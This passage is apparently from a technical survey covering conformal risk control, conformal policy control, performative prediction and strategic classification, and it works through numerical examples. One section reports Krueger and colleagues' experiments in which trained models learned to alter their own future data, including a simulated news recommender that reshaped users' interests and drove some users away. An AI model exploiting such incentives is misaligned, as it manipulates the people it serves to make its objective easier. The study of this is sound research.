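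B stands in for the unknown loss on the next case. With 99 calibration cases, losses of 0 or 1 and a limit α of 10%, the chosen setting can have a loss of 1 on at most nine of them. The expected loss on the next case is then at most α, provided that the cases are exchangeable and no case's loss rises as the setting becomes more cautious.

Many losses sometimes rise when the threshold becomes stricter. Suppose a chatbot's answer contains a false claim with a confidence score of 0.9 and a true claim with a score of 0.8. Raising the minimum score from 0.7 to 0.85 removes only the true claim, so the share of false claims rises from 50% to 100%.

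In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster and colleagues construct an example of how badly the choice can then go. In the version below, the limit is 10 and the largest possible loss is 15. Two of the three cases are picked at random for calibration, and the third is used as the test.

| Setting | Loss in case 1 | Loss in case 2 | Loss in case 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boldest | 15 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 10 |
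| Second boldest | 7.5 | 15 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Third boldest | 0 | 0 | 15 | 5 |
| Safe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The method starts at the safe setting and moves up the table for as long as the two calibration losses total 15 or less. If case 3 is the test, the method stops at the third boldest setting, because cases 1 and 2 total 22.5 at the next one. The test loss is then 15. If case 2 is the test, the method stops at the second boldest setting, where the test loss is also 15. If case 1 is the test, it reaches the boldest setting, and the test loss is again 15. The expected loss is therefore 15, although every setting in the table averages 10 or less.

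The choice fails because it is unstable, meaning that replacing one calibration case changes the chosen setting. Prinster and colleagues prove that starting from the safe end keeps the expected loss below α + Kε. Here ε is the average change in the chosen setting when one case is replaced, and K is the fastest rate at which a loss can change with the setting.

### Capping the distance from a safe policy

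Sometimes no setting can change the loss from a given action. A protein is either possible to make or not, whatever the laboratory's tolerance for failure. The laboratory can only change how often it proposes such proteins, which means changing its policy. Conformal policy control therefore starts with a safe policy, whose expected loss is known to be within the limit, and a new policy trained to earn more reward. It looks for the boldest compromise between them:

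1. For each action, take the smaller of two numbers: its probability under the new policy, and β times its probability under the safe policy.
2. Rescale the results so that they sum to 1.
3. Estimate the risk of this capped policy from past data, and keep raising β until the estimate would exceed the limit.

With three actions and β = 2, the first two steps look like this:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
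|---|---|---|---|
| Safe policy | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| New policy | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Twice the safe policy | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Smaller of new policy and twice the safe policy | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Capped policy after rescaling | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Capped policy divided by safe policy | 0.28 | 1.67 | 3.33 |

The last row contains the importance weights. Action 3 is 3.33 times as likely as under the safe policy, more than the bound of 2, because the cap applies before rescaling. The result is the safe policy if β is 1/6 or less, and the new policy if β is 6 or more.

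For the third step, suppose the safe policy has taken 1,000 actions. Action 1 caused harm 12 times out of 600, action 2 15 times out of 300, and action 3 20 times out of 100, so the safe policy's rate of harm is 4.7%. With the weights for β = 2, these 47 harms count as 95, or 9.5%. The method then counts the next action as a certain harm with the largest possible weight, which raises the estimate to 9.8%. With a limit of 10%, β could rise to about 2.1. The uncapped new policy has an estimated rate of 13.7%. If the same rates came from only 100 actions, the estimate for β = 2 would be 12.4%, and the method would choose a smaller β.

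A system can follow the capped policy without calculating all its probabilities, which matters when the actions are long sequences of text or amino acids. It draws an action from the new policy and keeps it with probability β times the action's probability under the safe policy divided by its probability under the new one, capped at 1. In the example, it always keeps actions 1 and 2 but keeps action 3 only a third of the time. Changing the risk limit requires a different β but no retraining.

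### What the theorem guarantees

Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss of the chosen policy is at most

α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where ε is now the expected relative change in β when one data point is replaced. With a limit of 10%, a largest loss of 1 and an ε of 2%, the expected loss is at most 11.8%.

Because of the cap, raising β by 1% changes no action's probability by more than about 1%, whatever the losses are. Conformal risk control needs a comparable assumption about the losses, which the user often can't check. The cap doesn't ensure that ε is small, however, so a user who wants the expected loss below α has to estimate the effect of replacing single data points and aim for a stricter limit.

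The theorem also requires exact permutation weights, which are based on every possible order of the data. In practice, Prinster and colleagues use the mixture approximation described earlier and estimate the largest possible weight from a sample of actions. The theorem does not cover either approximation, so the evidence that the practical version works comes from experiments.

### Tests on medical answers, active learning and sequence design

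The medical experiment tested only the choice of a threshold and did not change the policy. The data were GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to medical questions, split into claims that another model had checked against reference answers. The method removed claims with low confidence scores to limit the share of false claims among those left. Averaged over 25 random splits of the data, this share stayed at or below every target. The method kept at least as many true claims as two alternatives did, and often many more.

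In the active-learning experiment, an algorithm chose which data points to label in datasets on robot arms, aerofoil noise and medical spending. Prinster and colleagues marked some points as forbidden, picking ones that an algorithm looking for uncertain predictions would tend to choose. Their method kept the share of forbidden choices at the 20% limit while the model's predictions improved. In some cases the final model was more accurate than one trained without the limit.

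The third experiment imitated protein design. A small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols, an artificial test function scored them, and the researchers retrained the model on the scores after each round. Many sequences were infeasible, meaning they broke the function's rules and were useless. Without control, the share of infeasible proposals quickly rose above 80%. Control kept it near the chosen limit while the scores still improved. Limits above 60% led to slightly better sequences than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer trials.

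A limit above 60% makes sense when a failure only wastes a trial, but it provides little evidence about settings where a failure injures someone and the limit might be 1%. The constraints in the last two experiments were also artificial, so the tests show that the approximate weights can work but not how often they fail in real applications.

### From an average to a single deployment

Like coverage, the expected loss is an average over calibration sets, but an operator has only one set and wants to know the loss of the policy it produced. Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026) show in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* that with 500 calibration points and a 10% target, ordinary conformal prediction has a 48% chance of producing prediction sets that miss more than 10% of the time. The excess is usually small, since the miss rate has a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points.

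A stronger guarantee requires allowing fewer misses on the calibration data. The ordinary method allows the sets to miss up to 9.8% of the 500 calibration points. An analyst who wants 90% confidence that the true miss rate is below 10% can allow only 6.4%, by a formula that Hultberg and colleagues cite. Their own method allows 5.4% and gives 90% confidence that the true rate stays below 10% at every sample size as data accumulate. It assumes a loss that never rises as the sets grow and i.i.d. calibration data, so it doesn't apply directly to a policy that influences its own data.

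*High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) addresses that case, including both the average guarantee and the intractable weights.

The method for computing the weights starts with a table that has a row for each round's policy and a column for each data point. Each entry is the probability that the policy gives to that point's action. The Sinkhorn algorithm rescales the rows to sum to 1, then the columns, and repeats until every row and column sums to 1. The last row then approximates the permutation weights. For 20 points, each pass handles 400 numbers instead of every possible order of the points.

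The approximation can be crude for very small tables. Suppose the first round's policy chooses A with probability 0.8 and B with 0.2, the second round's policy chooses A with 0.4 and B with 0.6, and the data contain one of each. The order A then B has probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and B then A has probability 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. The probability that B came last is therefore 86%, but the Sinkhorn algorithm gives 71%. Guo and colleagues found only small errors in their experiments.

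They also prove that, under conditions they checked by experiment, an upper bound on the variance of their risk estimate is no higher than the corresponding bound for ordinary importance weighting. The bound is often only slightly lower. With 1,000 points and importance weights of at most 10, it falls by about 2%, but if the weights can reach 1,000, it falls by three quarters.

Guo and colleagues guard against selection by adding the same safety margin to every candidate's estimated risk. The margin must cover the largest underestimate among the candidates, so that with probability 1−δ no unsafe policy passes. Its size depends on how correlated the candidates' errors are. If 20 candidates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, a 90% margin is about 5.1 points. If all 20 have the same error, it is 2.6 points, the same as for a single candidate.

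Policies judged on the same data fall somewhere in between, and a bootstrap can estimate where they fall. It multiplies each data point's contribution to a candidate's error by a random number from a standard normal distribution and adds up the results. It uses the same random numbers for every candidate and records the largest total. The margin is the value that only a fraction δ of these largest totals exceed over many repetitions. An ordinary bootstrap would draw new samples from the data, which would destroy the order in which the policies collected it.

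The system may then deploy any candidate whose estimated risk plus the margin is below the limit, or the safe policy if none qualifies. The chance of deploying a policy that breaks the limit is at most δ in each round, but only as the amount of data goes to infinity. The proof also requires a fixed, finite list of candidates, a minimum probability for every action, and past policies that stabilize in a suitable sense. Conformal policy control with exact weights has a guarantee that holds for any sample size, but only on average.

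Two of the experiments involved real feedback between policy and data. In a breast cancer task that started with 50 cases and added 20 per round, the version that controls average risk kept the rate of missed cancers below 4% from the start, while the competing methods needed more data to get below 4%. The high-probability version had the lowest risk in this task and in a stock-picking task. Guo and colleagues also tested it on a safety quiz for language models and on the medical claims described above, but the results didn't influence later data in either test. On the medical claims, the method of Prinster and colleagues often let the share of false claims exceed the target for individual calibration sets, which a guarantee about averages allows.

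### A safe start and an unchanging world

Both methods need a policy that is already known to be safe. Prinster and colleagues point out that this can be any baseline with acceptable risk, including a previous version of the system. Somebody still has to establish that the risk is acceptable, which takes a lot of data when the limit is strict. To show with 95% confidence that a policy causes harm less than 1% of the time, an operator needs 299 uses in a row without harm.

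The safe policy also restricts what the system can learn. If the safe policy never takes an action, then β times that action's probability is zero for any β, and the capped policy never takes it either. Language models technically avoid this problem because they give every sequence some probability. But if a sequence's probability is one in a million, a few thousand past actions will contain no evidence about it, and the large weight reserved for the next action will keep β low.

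Reweighting corrects only for changes in the system's own choices. It is valid only if the situations the system encounters, and the harm each action does in them, stay the same. A medical chatbot calibrated on questions from doctors may exceed its limit when patients start using it. Prinster and colleagues recommend monitoring for such changes and recalibrating. If people change their behaviour in response to the policy, deployment itself violates this condition.

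In control engineering this happens constantly, because each action changes the situation for the next one. Engineers can protect a robot against errors in its model by adding a safety margin, which they can estimate from past runs by conformal prediction. But a new margin changes the controller, which takes the robot into different situations where the model's errors may be larger. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, give an example in which the model has the direction of the controls backwards. The old controller always keeps the system in the safe region, but the margin estimated from its runs makes the new controller push harder in the direction that the model treats as safe, which can drive the system out. They collect fresh calibration data under each new controller and limit how much any single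 update can increase the model's error. To set that limit, engineers need to know how strongly the system's path responds to a change in the controller.

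## What changes when outcomes respond to the prediction?

A borrower may default because of a model's prediction, whereas a protein's brightness doesn't depend on one. Suppose 1,000 past borrowers with identical records paid 5% interest, and 100 of them defaulted. A new model classifies people with this record as risky, so the lender charges the next 1,000 of them 10%, and 150 default. The inputs have the same distribution as before, so every importance weight is 1, and reweighting the old data still gives an estimated default rate of 10%, when the actual rate is 15%. Weighted conformal prediction also fails, because it too corrects only for changes in the distribution of inputs.

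The lender could treat the interest rate as another input, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field. But the lender would then need data on similar borrowers who had paid 10%.

Researchers call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. The lender's prediction is self-fulfilling, while a navigation app's can be self-defeating, because drivers who follow it may jam the road predicted to be fastest.

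A self-defeating prediction can make the next model's predictions wrong. Suppose a group of patients has a 60% risk of death, and a hospital gives extra treatment to anyone with a predicted risk above 50%, which cuts the risk to 5%. The first model, trained on data from before the hospital used predictions, predicts 60%. The hospital treats these patients and 5% die. A second model trained on the new data predicts 5%, so the hospital stops the extra treatment and 60% die again. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024) simulate this pattern in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems via Causal Domain Shift*.

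### Stable points and performative optima

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced the general theory. A distribution map D assigns to each model θ the data distribution D(θ) that results from deploying the model. The performative risk of θ is its expected loss on D(θ), and the performative optimum is the model with the lowest performative risk.

A stable point is a model that has the lowest expected loss of all models on the data its own deployment produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a developer can check stability with data from one deployment, but checking optimality requires knowing how every other model would perform on the data its own deployment would produce.

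An example from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues shows the difference. Each person has an input x of 1 or −1. The model has one parameter, t, and estimates the probability of success as 1/2 + tx. The true probability is 1/2 + (m + et)x, where m is half the difference between the two groups' success rates when everyone gets the same prediction, and e measures how strongly outcomes follow predictions. The outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome.

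The best prediction for any dataset is the true probability, so retraining replaces t with m + et. The stable point is therefore t = m/(1−e). The performative risk works out as 1/4 − 2mt + (1−2e)t², which is lowest at t = m/(1−2e). With m = 0.1 and e = 0.3, the results are:

| Model | t | Predicted success, x = −1 | Actual success, x = −1 | Predicted success, x = 1 | Actual success, x = 1 | Performative risk |
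|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for everyone | 0 | 50% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 0.2500 |
| Best model for those data | 0.1 | 40% | 37% | 60% | 63% | 0.2340 |
| Stable point | 0.143 | 35.7% | 35.7% | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.2296 |
| Performative optimum | 0.25 | 25% | 32.5% | 75% | 67.5% | 0.2250 |

The stable point's predictions match the true probabilities exactly. The optimum's predictions are 7.5 percentage points too extreme, but they push the true probabilities further from 50%, which makes outcomes easier to predict. This lowers the loss by more than the error in the predictions raises it.

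### When does retraining converge?

Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining, which leads to a stable point under conditions on three quantities:

- **Sensitivity, ε.** If two models' parameters are a distance d apart, their data distributions are at most εd apart. The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.
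- **Smoothness, β.** The slope of the loss with respect to the parameters changes by at most β when a data point, or the parameters, move by one unit.
- **Strong convexity, γ.** The loss is bowl-shaped in the parameters, and its slope changes by at least γ for each unit that the parameters move.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable point if εβ < γ. To see why, take two deployed models θ and θ′ that are a distance d apart, and suppose retraining turns them into G and G′. If neither lies at the edge of the allowed range, the proof takes four steps:

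1. G′ minimises the expected loss on D(θ′), so the slope at G′ is zero on those data.
2. Moving from D(θ′) to D(θ) shifts the data by at most εd, so the slope at G′ changes by at most βεd.
3. On D(θ), the slope is zero at G. If G and G′ are a distance r apart, the slope at G′ is therefore at least γr.
4. Hence γr ≤ βεd, and r ≤ (εβ/γ)d.

Retraining thus multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is below 1, retraining is a contraction, and repeating it converges to the same model from any starting point. In the example with two groups, β and γ are both 2 and the sensitivity ε is 0.3, so the ratio is also 0.3. Starting from t = 0, retraining gives 0.1, 0.13, 0.139 and 0.1417, and each step removes 70% of the remaining distance to the limit, 0.1429.

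The limit on sensitivity can't be relaxed in general. Suppose a model predicts a single number θ, the outcome is always 1 + εθ, and the loss is the squared error. Smoothness and convexity are again equal, so the condition is ε < 1. With ε = 0.5, retraining from 0 gives 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and approaches 2. With ε = 2, it gives 1, 3, 7 and 15, and keeps growing, even though −1 is a stable point. Without strong convexity, retraining can alternate between two models forever, however small the sensitivity is. The hospital's models alternate because the sensitivity there is unbounded. An arbitrarily small change in a prediction near 50% can change the risk of death from 5% to 60%.

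The condition is often stricter than necessary for a particular problem. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues simulated credit scoring with borrowers who adjust their records. Retraining that took one small step on each new dataset converged at the lower sensitivities they tried, even though those sensitivities did not meet the theorem's condition for that version of retraining.

Neural networks don't satisfy the condition, because their loss isn't convex in the parameters. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, assume instead that the model's parameters affect the data only through its predictions. The loss then needs to be strongly convex only in the predictions, as squared error is. But they need a stricter limit on how the data can change. In particular, any kind of data point that is possible under one model must be possible under every other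 model. Their theorem guarantees convergence to a single set of predictions if the class of models is convex, and otherwise to a small region around a stable model.

These theorems assume that the developer sees the whole distribution after each deployment. When the developer sees only a sample, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove that retraining still gets within a distance δ of the stable point, but the required sample size grows like 1/(εδ)^k for data with k variables. With ten inputs and a label (k = 11), halving δ multiplies the required sample size by about 2,000. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) derive confidence intervals for this setting in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*.

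Retraining doesn't generally find the performative optimum. If the loss changes by at most L when a data point moves one unit, every stable point is within 2Lε/γ of every optimum. In the two-group example, with t between 0 and 1, this bound is 0.6 and the actual distance is 0.107. Finding the optimum is harder because the performative risk may not be bowl-shaped, even when retraining is certain to converge.

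### Accurate forecasts without a stable model

Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because people react to them. In 1954, Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that accurate forecasts can exist even when people react to them. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows how to find such forecasts without assuming any limit on how abruptly outcomes respond to them.

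Here, forecasts are accurate if they are calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the people who receive a forecast of 30% experience the event. No single forecast is calibrated for the hospital's patients, because any forecast above 50% leads to a 5% death rate and any other forecast leads to 60%. But if the hospital randomly gives 18% of the patients a forecast just above 50% and the rest a forecast just below it, about 50% of all the patients die. The forecasts are then right on average, but only when the two groups are combined.

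Perdomo's method corrects each forecast for past errors, so that the errors average out even if an adversary chooses each outcome after seeing the forecast. After n rounds, the forecaster has n forecasting rules and picks one at random for each new person. The forecaster fixed each rule before its outcome appeared, so the running sum of the deviations of the observed errors from their expected values is a martingale, as with the bandit algorithms.

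This gives a guarantee that survives feedback. Suppose the forecaster wants to check ten average errors, such as the error among women or among people with forecasts near 30%. With 100,000 observed outcomes, there is a 95% probability that all ten are below about 0.04. Each error is averaged over the whole population, so the error within a group that makes up a tenth of the population could be ten times as large. The method also assumes that a forecast affects only the outcome of the person who receives it, and that the inputs stay the same.

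Perdomo proves that calibrated forecasts are stable for squared error but can have the highest performative risk of any forecast. Suppose an event happens with whatever probability the forecaster announces, so that every forecast is calibrated. Announcing 50% gives an expected squared error of 0.25, the highest possible, while announcing 0% or 100% gives zero error.

### Is low performative risk desirable?

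In the example with two groups, the performative optimum lowers the success rate of people with x = −1 to 32.5%, compared with 40% if everyone gets the same prediction. If success means finishing school, the model has become more accurate by making disadvantaged students fail more often.

Minimising performative risk can also discourage useful warnings, because squared error penalises predictions of failure that help to prevent the failure. Suppose schools help students who receive low predictions, so that e = −0.3. The stable point is then t = 0.077 and the optimum is t = 0.0625. The optimum understates the difference between the groups, so the weaker group gets less help than at the stable point and the actual difference is larger.

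Ordinary training doesn't search for the optimum, but small changes to the training procedure can have a similar effect to searching for it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. In their simplest test, a model predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one number makes the other easier to predict at the next step by removing its randomness. Ordinary gradient descent did not teach the model to do this because it reduces only the current loss.

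Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many models in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. With large populations, the models often learned to give the worse prediction now, which made later predictions easier. The loss function was the same, but the selection step favoured models that had made their own future data easier to predict.

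A second test showed that this can happen without an extra selection step. At each step, an agent could take an action that raised its immediate reward but lowered the next one by twice as much. Krueger and colleagues set Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, to ignore future rewards, so it should always have taken that action. But in three of five runs, it chose the other action 80–90% of the time. The agent tended to repeat its actions, so its estimates mixed the effect of the current action with that of the previous one.

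Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing users a topic increased their interest in it, and users who disliked the recommendations became less likely to return. Population-based training improved the recommender's accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user remained. At equal accuracy, population-based training caused larger changes than ordinary training only when accuracy was above 60%.

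To remove the incentive, Krueger and colleagues rotated the models among copies of the environment, so that a model's changes benefited whichever model came next. This mostly worked in the two simple tests but not in the recommender. All the environments were artificial, and the researchers designed each one so that a model could shift the data. The experiments therefore show that a change in the training method can lead a model to exploit such opportunities, but not how often this happens in real products.

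Krueger and colleagues regard this behaviour as cheating in a news recommender, but not in a system that warns drivers of collisions, which is meant to change the outcome. Perdomo similarly argues that the loss should reflect what people want from the predictions. A school could, for example, choose a loss that rewards graduation directly. Boeken and colleagues propose that a warning system should predict what would happen if nobody used it. The hospital's model would then keep predicting 60%, although only 5% of the patients die. The hospital would judge the system by the deaths it prevents.

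### Slow and lasting responses

The original theory assumes that the environment has no memory, so deploying the same model at two different times must produce the same distribution, whatever came before. Kehrenberg and colleagues distinguish this from "stateful" versions of the theory, in which the distribution depends on both the model and the current state of the population.

When outcomes respond slowly, a short trial can be misleading. Suppose the model in the two-group example has been at its stable point for a long time, and the developer replaces it with the performative optimum. Each month, the success rates move 20% of the remaining way towards their new long-run values. The new model's risk is 0.238 in the first month, compared with 0.230 for the old model, and it falls below the old model's only from the sixth month. A three-month trial would therefore favour the wrong model.

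Slow responses also change how fast retraining converges, and can make it converge when it otherwise wouldn't. If the developer instead retrains every month, the stable point is the same, but each retraining removes only 14% of the remaining distance to it, rather than 70%. In the example where the outcome is 1 + εθ, setting ε = −2 makes retraining overshoot the stable point by more each time. If outcomes move only 20% of the way to their new value after each retraining, it converges.

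Some effects of deploying a model are permanent. Users who leave a recommender because of one model may not return for the next, and in the urn model of policing, early discoveries determine the long-run split of patrols. In such cases a model has no single performative risk, because its loss depends on which models came before it. A developer who tests model A and then model B can't assume that going back to A will restore A's earlier results.

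### Detecting performative effects

An accurate model would find a high default rate among people with high predicted risk even if its predictions influenced no one, so this pattern doesn't show that the predictions cause defaults. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning predictions at random before deployment. If outcomes differ between people given a prediction of 1 and those given 0, the predictions must have caused the difference.

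They estimate the minimum number of people in each group as

N = 3.84 × [2(a+b) − (a+b)²] / [2(a−b)²],

where a and b are the outcome rates in the two groups, and the test has a 5% false alarm rate. If the rates are 50% and 55%, N is about 770. If they are 90% and 91%, it is about 6,600. These numbers are too small for a reliable test, because the formula gives the size at which the expected difference only just reaches significance. A test of that size misses the effect about half the time, and detecting it 80% of the time takes about twice as many people.

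Random predictions may also be unethical, for instance if they determine who receives palliative care. The test compares only overall averages, so it can miss predictions that help one group and harm another.

Predictions can also affect which cases arrive next, as when spammers learn what gets past a filter. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, test for this by dividing the inputs into bands, assigning each band a prediction, and periodically swapping the predictions. They check whether the prediction assigned to a band affects how common cases in that band become. In simulations where predictions had no effect on which cases arrived, the method raised a false alarm in 0–20% of runs, depending on the setting, although its nominal significance level was 1%.

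Boeken and colleagues prove that an analyst who lacks such experiments can't determine the effect of a deployment without further assumptions. A hospital might assume, for example, that its alarms affect deaths only through treatment, and that doctors don't choose treatments using information missing from the records. It could then use data on treatments and deaths from before deployment to estimate what would happen with the system, or data from after deployment to estimate what would happen without it. Even simple follow-up is rare. A review they cite, of medical AI devices that the American regulator approved between 2015 and 2020, found hardly any evaluations after deployment.

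When a model is judged on data from its existing users, their reactions to its predictions can make it look better than it is. In the worst case studied in *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026), an app's existing users behave as it predicts while the wider population does the opposite. The paper proves limits on the resulting error and shows that the more a model changes the world, the less it can learn from it.

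### Early warnings in schools

Some of the best field evidence comes from systems that schools use to predict which students may drop out. These predictions are meant to be self-defeating, because schools use them to decide whom to help. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated one such system with data on more than 200,000 students. Nearly 97% of the students it classed as low-risk graduated on time, compared with 70% of those it classed as high-risk.

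To estimate the effect of the predictions, they compared students just above and just below the cut-offs between risk categories, who are similar but receive different labels. A higher-risk label appeared to increase the chance of graduating on time by 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2% to 12%, so the data are consistent with both a useful effect and no effect. Excluding zero would take about twice as much data if the estimate stayed at 5%. The comparison applies only to students near a cut-off, and doesn't measure the system's effect on students at much higher risk.

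How the schools used the predictions is also unclear. About two thirds of districts used the system regularly, but according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, the state gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores and didn't systematically record what help students received. A small effect could mean that the help didn't work or that few students got any.

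Randomised trials of similar systems have found modest benefits. In one trial with 73 schools and about 38,000 students, roughly half the schools introduced an early-warning system. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues report that chronic absence fell slightly after a year, with no effect on other measured outcomes such as suspensions or low grades. A second trial, with 41 schools over two years, led to similar conclusions. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023), however, cites the first trial as evidence that these systems also reduce course failure.

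More accurate predictions might not have helped much in Wisconsin. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues calculate that schools could have targeted help just as effectively using only information about schools and districts, such as their size, budget and average income. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts.

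## What changes when people alter their data to get a better decision?

In the general theory of performative prediction, data can respond to a model in any way. Strategic classification is the special case in which people alter their own data to get the decision they want. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that admits children from homes with many books, because such children tend to do well. Parents who learn of the rule can buy books just to get their children admitted, even if nobody will read them.

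In the model, an institution first publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people according to their features. Each person then makes the least burdensome change that secures acceptance, provided that the benefit of acceptance outweighs the burden. This choice is called the person's best response. Changing the features doesn't change the label; for example, unread books don't make a child a better student. The institution's loss is the share of people it classifies wrongly after they respond.

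Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues write this as a distribution map. For each decision rule, the map gives the distribution of data that results when people from the original population change their features as a best response to the rule and keep their original labels. An institution that knows the cost function for these changes therefore knows the map before it deploys a rule.

### A cutoff within reach

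Suppose a lender's scores are uniform between 0 and 1, and applicants above 0.5 are qualified, meaning they would repay. A loan is worth £1,000 to every applicant, and raising a score by 0.01 costs £50, so applicants will raise their scores by up to 0.2 to get one.

| Cutoff | Original scores that pass | Wrong decisions | Qualified people who must pay to pass | Average cost per qualified person |
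|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | above 0.3 | 20% | none | £0 |
| 0.6 | above 0.4 | 10% | 20% | £50 |
| 0.7 | above 0.5 | 0% | 40% | £200 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, everyone whose score started between 0.3 and 0.5 raises it to exactly 0.5, and none of them is qualified. Suppose the lender later learns who was qualified, even among those it rejected. On these data a cutoff just above 0.5 makes no errors, so retraining raises the cutoff slightly. Applicants then aim for the new cutoff, and the lender raises it again.

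As the cutoff rises, more of the people bunched at it are qualified. At a cutoff of 0.6, these people had original scores between 0.4 and 0.6, and half are qualified. Accepting all of them or rejecting all of them makes 10% of decisions wrong, so retraining stops. A lender that anticipates how people will respond chooses 0.7, which only qualified people can reach. That cutoff is also a stable point because it makes no errors, but retraining that starts from 0.5 never reaches it.

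Importance weights can't correct for this shift because it changes the relation between the recorded score and the label. Everyone who scored 0.6 used to be qualified, but under a cutoff of 0.6 only half are.

### What a sample of unaltered data can guarantee

Suppose the lender knows the costs of altering a score and has an i.i.d. sample from before anyone had a reason to alter theirs. It can calculate how each person in the sample would respond to any given rule and whether the decision would then be right. These simulated losses are i.i.d., so Hoeffding's inequality gives the usual margin for the rule's error rate after deployment. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021), in *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, train models by minimising the average simulated loss, using a smooth approximation of the best response.

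Training searches through infinitely many rules, so the margin must hold for all of them at once. Whether it can depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of rules can label in every possible way. Cutoffs have a VC dimension of 1, because no cutoff accepts a lower score while rejecting a higher one. If the dimension is finite, enough data will bring the chosen rule's error as close as desired to that of the best rule in the class. The number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the dimension.

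When people can alter their features, a rule in effect accepts anyone who can reach an acceptable set of features. This gives an induced rule on the original features, and the induced rules determine how hard learning is. If people can raise their scores by up to 0.2, a cutoff of 0.7 induces a cutoff of 0.5 on original scores. The induced rule is still a cutoff, so cutoffs are no harder to learn than before. Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues (2020) prove in *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* that for linear rules on d features, the induced rules have a VC dimension of at most d + 1 if a given change is equally hard to make from every starting point. If the difficulty depends on the starting point, the VC dimension can be infinite with only two features.

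Hardt and colleagues studied separable costs, where the cost of changing one's features is a number for the new features minus a number for the old ones, or zero if the difference is negative. The lowest-cost acceptable features are then the same for everyone, so every rule acts as a cutoff on a single number. This makes learning easy but limits how accurate any rule can be.

Gaming can also make an easy learning problem impossible. In *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability*, Filmus, Moran and colleagues (2026) construct rules on a line that each accept only a few isolated points. The rule for the set {1, 3}, for example, accepts 1.101 and 3.101, where the decimals encode the set. No two rules accept the same point, so the VC dimension is 1. If people can move by 1/3, someone at 1.333 can reach 1.101 and someone at 3.333 can reach 3.101, but someone at 2.333 can reach neither.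 So for any subset of the people at 1.333, 2.333, 3.333 and so on, some rule accepts exactly those people. In the full construction, the VC dimension becomes infinite once people can move, and no amount of data is enough to learn the rules.

Such rules are artificial. Filmus and colleagues prove that learnability survives when one formula describes the rules and another describes the possible moves, provided each formula has a fixed number of parameters and is built from arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials and logarithms. This covers decision trees and common neural networks of a fixed size. The general theorem gives no sufficient number of examples, but Filmus and colleagues derive explicit numbers for a narrower class of formulas.

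Limiting the number of possible moves also limits how much the dimension can grow. *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) shows that if each person has at most k possible moves, the dimension grows by a factor of at most roughly log k. Raising k from 10 to 1,000 triples this maximum factor.

The best rule can be hard to compute even with enough data. Hardt and colleagues proved that even approximating the best rule is NP-hard for general cost functions. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, it is also intractable to find a rule that no small change would improve.

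### Unknown costs and altered data

If the lender misjudges the costs, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose people can actually raise their scores by 0.25. The cutoff of 0.7 then wrongly accepts 5% of applicants. But if all original scores lay between 0.45 and 0.55, everyone would pass and half the decisions would be wrong. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2023) proves a general version of this result for linear rules. For any two different sets of relative costs, there is a population on which a rule that is perfect under one set does no better than chance under the other.

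They propose listing the plausible costs and choosing the classifier whose worst error over that list is smallest. If the reach is between 0.2 and 0.3 and scores are uniform, a cutoff of 0.75 misclassifies at most 5% of people. The error in real populations may also be smaller than the worst case. Hardt and colleagues' method beat a standard classifier in experiments on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, even when they had substantially misjudged the costs and the amount of gaming.

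Designing a decision rule requires some knowledge of how people can alter their data. *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (2025) points out that if everyone can imitate everyone else, a rule that accepts even one person accepts the whole population.

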